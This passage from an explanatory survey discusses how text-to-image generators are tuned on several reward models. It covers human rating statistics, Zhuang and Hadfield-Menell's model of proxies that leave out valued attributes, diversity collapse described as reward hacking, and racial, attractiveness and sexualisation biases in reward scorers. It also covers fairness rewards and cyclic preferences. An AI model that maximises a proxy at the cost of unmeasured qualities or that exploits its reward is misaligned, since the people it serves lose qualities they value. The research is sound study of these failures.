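Researchers still check automatic judges against human ratings, but a careless human study can also mislead. If a study asks raters only which picture is better, each rater decides how to weigh beauty against text alignment. The same problem affects a model that replaces the raters. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* instructs its judge that a picture with major errors should usually lose "even if the image looks polished". That rule is sensible, but it determines how the judge weighs errors against polish, and a different rule could change the winner.

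Asking about each quality separately avoids this. Kamath and colleagues needed only judgements of text alignment, but they also asked whether the picture was of good quality, so that annotators would be less likely to mark a correct picture as wrong because it was ugly. The conflict between Parrot's raters and its CLIP score suggests that even separate questions may not fully keep raters' judgements of one quality from affecting another. Raters should also see the pictures in random order and not know which generator made them.

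A study with more comparisons can detect smaller differences. With $n$ independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about $0.98/\sqrt n$, which is 10 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 3 for 1,000. A study needs nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

Several votes on one pair of pictures give less information than the same number of votes on different pairs, because raters tend to agree. If $m$ people judge each pair and their votes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of votes is the total divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 votes in the CaPO study, five for each pair, would be equivalent to about 450 independent votes, and the margin of error would be 4.6 points instead of 3.1. The 54.5% win rate against the original SDXL would then be just within the margin of error of 50%.

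### Checking a claim of a better trade-off

These questions catch most of the problems:

1. Does the new method dominate the old one, or does the summary number hide a loss on some reward?
2. Does the order stay the same with other units, another reference point and equal numbers of settings?
3. Which scores did the training use, and which of the others learned from similar data?
4. Has anyone checked the automatic judge against people on generators as recent as these?
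5. Is the lead larger than the variation between seeds and between training runs?
6. Did the baseline get the same rewards, the same computing time and as many attempts at tuning?
7. Did people judge each quality separately, without knowing which generator made which picture, and on enough different prompts?

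## What do the rewards leave out, and who decides the balance?

Even an exact Pareto front, found with no reward hacking and no errors in the comparisons, would reflect only what the reward models measure, so a quality without a reward could disappear while every score stayed high. Someone would also still have to choose a point on the front, because no generator on it dominates another.

### When a valued quality has no reward

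*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the harm that results when an objective leaves something out. In its model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine maximises a proxy, a measure that depends on only some of the attributes.

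If the machine reaches a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still improve the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a measured one, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The person values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only the first two. If the system raises those two equally and lowers the others equally, the proxy keeps rising. Total utility climbs to 20, when all four values are 5, but then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, when the first two are 7.07 and the others are zero.

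The loss can also be unlimited if, for every utility level $u$, the achievable states with $U\ge u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Then, for any $u$, complete optimisation brings utility down to $u$ or lower, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Image training meets these assumptions only in part. An omitted quality need not compete with the measured ones. In the CaPO experiments, for example, training on text alignment alone also raised the aesthetic score. Developers also stop training early or add a KL penalty, so optimisation is never complete. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for predicting what will happen.

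Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, since it restrains good and bad changes alike. The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at that point. Utility then rises as long as the machine moves in small steps and doesn't waste resources, but the person has to notice which attribute is getting worse.

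### Variety

Variety is the clearest example of what the rewards leave out. It is a property of a set of pictures, so a reward model that scores one picture at a time can't measure it. A generator's probabilities also add up to one, so making one picture more often means making others less often.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that without a penalty, the generator with the highest expected reward makes only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. Any other picture would lower the average, unless it tied for first place. The proof holds for any reward, including a weighted sum of several. Jena and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking and conclude that flaws in the reward don't cause it. That is true of the lost variety, but the proof doesn't explain why pictures get ugly, because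 with a perfect reward the one remaining picture would be excellent.

Their experiments trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2 by backpropagating the reward. After training on PickScore, SDXL's pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn lost most of their variety in pose and background. A KL penalty helped, but its best strength depended on the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best with a coefficient of 0.1 and broke down at 10, a value that worked well for SDXL. Each setting needed its own training run of 32 GPU-hours.

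Jena and colleagues propose a change to sampling instead. At each step, the program mixes the predictions of the original and the tuned model:

$$\epsilon=\gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{ref}}+(1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_\theta$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last, so the original model sets the layout, which accounts for most of the variety, and the tuned model finishes the details. Diffusion Blend mixes the same two predictions but keeps the weight constant. In these tests, the changing weight gave better combinations of reward and variety than a KL penalty or a scaled-down LoRA. In a study with more than 1,500 votes, the 36 participants also preferred its results to the tuned model's for variety and quality, though that model had no penalty, which made it easier to beat on variety.

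The algorithm also affects how much variety a generator loses in training. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) trained generators on an aesthetic reward and measured how much their pictures of each of four animals varied. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, gave the least variety for every animal. LOOP, which compares several pictures for the same prompt, kept variety high and reached a higher reward than PPO, so PPO's loss of variety was avoidable.

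A developer could also add diversity as another reward. But *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, a gain in diversity can offset a fall in the original reward. A batch with one bizarre, badly made picture could then score higher than a batch of good ones. In the paper's toy example, every picture instead has to reach a minimum reward.

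### Who appears in the pictures

Most prompts that mention a person don't specify race, age or looks, and no common reward measures how a generator fills these in. But several reward models influence these details. *Bias at the End of the Score* tested this by changing only the random noise a picture starts from, in small steps that raise the reward model's score. Each run began with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor".

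When HPS was the score, an automatic classifier labelled the person White at the end in 89% of the pictures that began with a non-White person. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Most pictures that began with a White person still showed one at the end. In a separate test, PickScore raised the share of pictures flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These tests did not train the generator, so the effects of training may differ in size, but training on these scores would push in the same direction. Using HPS and ImageReward together would not help, because they share the same racial bias.

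Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one such bias to human judgements. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. People tended to rank one real photograph above another if they found the face more attractive, even when they were asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

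The reward models also favored more attractive faces. When Mannering and colleagues edited faces to look more or less attractive, the edit correlated with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and ImageReward (0.30). After training on preference scores, generators made faces that were younger, more often female and more attractive according to an automatic rating.

The bias can override the prompt. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", images from the generator PixArt-α initially had an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising the starting noise for HPSv2.1 raised this average to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, although it is supposed to reward images that match the prompt.

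*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) tuned a video generator on HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore in turn, and found that gender bias worsened with some reward models and lessened with others. A developer who picks a scorer for its accuracy therefore also affects who appears in the pictures, perhaps without knowing it.

### Adding the missing quality

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) turns representation into five rewards, one for each perceived racial category. A classifier scores how strongly each picture shows each category. A picture's five scores always add up to one, so rewarding their sum would give every picture the same reward and the model nothing to learn from. The method, MultiMaxPO, instead takes the highest score for each category across a set of pictures and adds those five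 scores together.

Suppose there are two categories, and three pictures score (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The best scores in the two categories are 0.9 and 0.8, so the set's total is 1.7. Without the third picture, the best score in the second category would drop to 0.2, so that picture gets a credit of 0.6. By the same calculation, the first gets 0.1 and the second gets nothing. Training therefore favours the third picture, which scores well in the category where the others score poorly.

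If each picture clearly belongs to one category, and category $d$ appears with probability $q_d$, the expected score of a set of $k$ pictures is

$$\sum_d\big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big]$$

For $k$ above 1, this is highest when all categories are equally likely.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 200 prompts about occupations. The fairness score is 1 when all five categories are equally common and 0 when only one appears. It comes from FairFace, a classifier that wasn't used in training.

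| Version | Fairness | PickScore (rescaled) | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.494 | 0.784 | 5.42 | 0.222 |
| Weak Guidance (no reward training) | 0.738 | 0.733 | 5.51 | 0.156 |
| GRPO with counts of each category | 0.561 | 0.784 | 5.43 | 0.222 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.793 | 5.56 | 0.225 |

MultiMaxPO dominates the other three versions on these four scores, so the original generator was not on the Pareto front, and representation could be made fairer without lowering quality. The gain was smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where fairness rose from 0.387 to 0.581.

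The average also doesn't show how narrow many individual batches still were. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, only 19% of batches of 16 pictures included all five categories, compared with 9% for the original model and the 86% that would be expected from a perfectly even generator. The method can't produce a group that the generator never makes. Onoda and colleagues also relied on automatic classifiers throughout.

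Someone also has to define the categories and choose the target. The experiments aimed for equal shares, but a developer might prefer shares that match a country's population or the relevant occupation. Onoda and colleagues note that equal shares don't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. Developers can protect an omitted quality by measuring it, but they then have another decision to make about balance.

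### Where developers set the balance

Methods that select by Pareto dominance still involve a decision about how to balance the rewards. Parrot and CaPO both use Pareto fronts and then combine the rewards with equal weights. In other methods, the decision is spread over steps that look purely technical.

| Decision | How it affects the balance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which scorers to include | Overlapping scorers count a quality more than once | PickScore alongside an aesthetic score |
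| How to put scores on one scale | The scale sets how much of one quality is worth a given amount of another | One standard deviation of beauty for one of text alignment |
| Which scorers to drop | A quality may lose its only protection | GPT-4o removed HPS and CLIP during the optimal-transport run |
| When to stop | Later checkpoints often favour the rewards that are still rising | CLIP kept rising while a preference score fell |
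| Which default users get | Many users may never change it | All four tags switched on in Parrot |

The scores cannot show which choice is correct for any of these decisions. Developers can at least report their choices, along with the results at other settings, so that users can see the rejected alternatives.

### Whose taste is it?

Developers often use a human preference score to set the balance, on the grounds that people have already weighed the competing qualities, but the task those people were given differs between scores. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous users who wrote their own prompts and followed the instruction "Click the image you personally prefer". For ImageReward and version 2 of HPS, annotators ranked images made from other people's prompts.

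The person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted, which an annotator has to guess. But people who choose to use an image-generation app may have unusual tastes, and because these users were anonymous, it is hard to check how well they represent other people.

People also disagree. The annotators of *NegT2IBench* sometimes differed even about what a picture contained, and disagreement is probably more common on questions of taste. A single score can't distinguish raters with different tastes from raters with no settled taste. If 60% of raters prefer a painterly picture and 40% a photographic one, the Bradley–Terry model gives a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. It would give the same difference if the raters had no settled tastes and each chose the painterly picture six times out of ten.

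Training can then make a generator produce almost only what a modest majority prefers. If the pretrained generator makes both pictures equally often, tuning with $\beta=1$ gives the painterly one 60% of the time, which matches the votes, while $\beta=0.1$ gives it about 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer photographs then almost never get one, even though the reward model predicted the votes perfectly.

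### A separate reward for each person

One alternative is to estimate a reward for each user. In the simplest version, everyone shares the same scorers, but each user has their own weights in the sum, fitted to their choices between pairs of pictures. An adjustable generator such as ParetoSlider could then take the normalised weights as its preference vector, so the user wouldn't have to set a slider by hand.

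Personal weights would serve both groups in the last example, but they must be estimated from each user's choices between pictures. If two pictures typically differ by one point on a score, the standard error of a user's weight on that score is at least about $2/\sqrt n$ after $n$ choices. After 25 choices, an estimated weight of 1 could plausibly mean anything from 0.2 to 1.8. A program can reduce this error by starting from the average user's weights and adjusting them gradually, though people with unusual tastes would then wait longest for pictures they like.

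Personal weights also can't restore a quality that none of the shared scorers measures. If every scorer favours young faces, no set of positive weights will remove the bias. A more flexible model could learn each person's taste directly from the pictures, but it would need even more choices from them. It might also keep showing people what they already like, and it requires a stored record of their preferences.

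### When preferences go in circles

Using an average score also assumes that pictures can be ranked. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that people's preferences can form cycles, especially when they come from different groups. The rewards' votes in BalancedDPO can form cycles too. For example, raters might prefer picture X to Y 90% of the time, Y to Z 60% of the time, and Z to X 60% of the time.

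A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks the pictures by their average win rates, which are 65% for X, 50% for Z and 35% for Y. A generator tuned strongly on these scores ends up making only X, but one that makes only Z would beat it in 60% of comparisons.

Hu and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a generator that no rival can beat more than half the time. In this example, it makes X and Y one sixth of the time each and Z two thirds of the time. To check, consider how each picture does against this mixture, counting a picture as winning half the time against itself:

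- X wins $\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.9)+\tfrac23(0.4)=0.5$.
- Y wins $\tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac23(0.6)=0.5$.
- Z wins $\tfrac16(0.6)+\tfrac16(0.4)+\tfrac23(0.5)=0.5$.

No picture wins more than half the time, so no mixture of them can either. Z is common in the equilibrium because it limits how often X wins, and X would otherwise dominate because of its large margin over Y.

The method, Diff.-NPO, approaches the equilibrium by having the generator compete with its own previous version $p_s$. The ideal update is

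$$p_{s+1}(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\tau/\eta}\;p_s(x)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(x\succ p_s)}{\eta}\Big)$$

where $P(x\succ p_s)$ is the chance that picture $x$ beats one from the previous version. The constant $\tau$ sets the pull towards the pretrained model, and a larger $\eta$ makes each update smaller. If the previous version made X 80% of the time and the others 10% each, Z would win 57% of comparisons and X 53%, so the update would favour Z more.

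Computing these win rates exactly would take too many comparisons, so in practice the program makes two pictures, has a judge pick the better one and trains with a loss like DPO's. Each round therefore still fits Bradley–Terry-style scores, but it uses the current generator's pictures, so the scores can change as the mixture does. Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL this way and report better results than earlier methods that learn from preferences.

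A Nash equilibrium can handle cyclic preferences and still exclude a minority's taste. The preferences between painterly and photographic pictures don't form a cycle, and without a KL penalty the equilibrium produces the painterly picture every time. Adding the penalty keeps some photographs, as it does in ordinary training. Even when preferences do form a cycle, the equilibrium gives each user a random draw from everyone's tastes. If the cycle arises because three groups each have a consistent but different ranking, personal rewards would remove it and give each group its favourite.

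### The case for one default

A single shared generator has some advantages over personal rewards and sliders, though it can look crude beside them. Most people who type a prompt want a good picture and don't want to choose weights. A new user has no history to learn from, so even a personalised system needs a starting point. When rewards mostly rise together, as they often did in the CaPO experiments, one generator can also improve on the original for nearly everyone.

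A shared default is also easier to check. A team can test one generator for sexualised pictures of women or narrow representation, publish the results and correct the faults. Thousands of personal settings would be much harder to test, and some could bring those faults back. Some standards also shouldn't depend on the user's taste, because the images also affect the people in them and those who see them later.

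These arguments support having a default, but they don't determine what it should be. They are also weaker for qualities such as painterly or photographic style, where people want different things and a wrong guess does little harm. For those, a developer could let users choose while keeping shared limits on harms to other people. People again have to decide which qualities users should control and which need shared limits, because no reward model can determine this.
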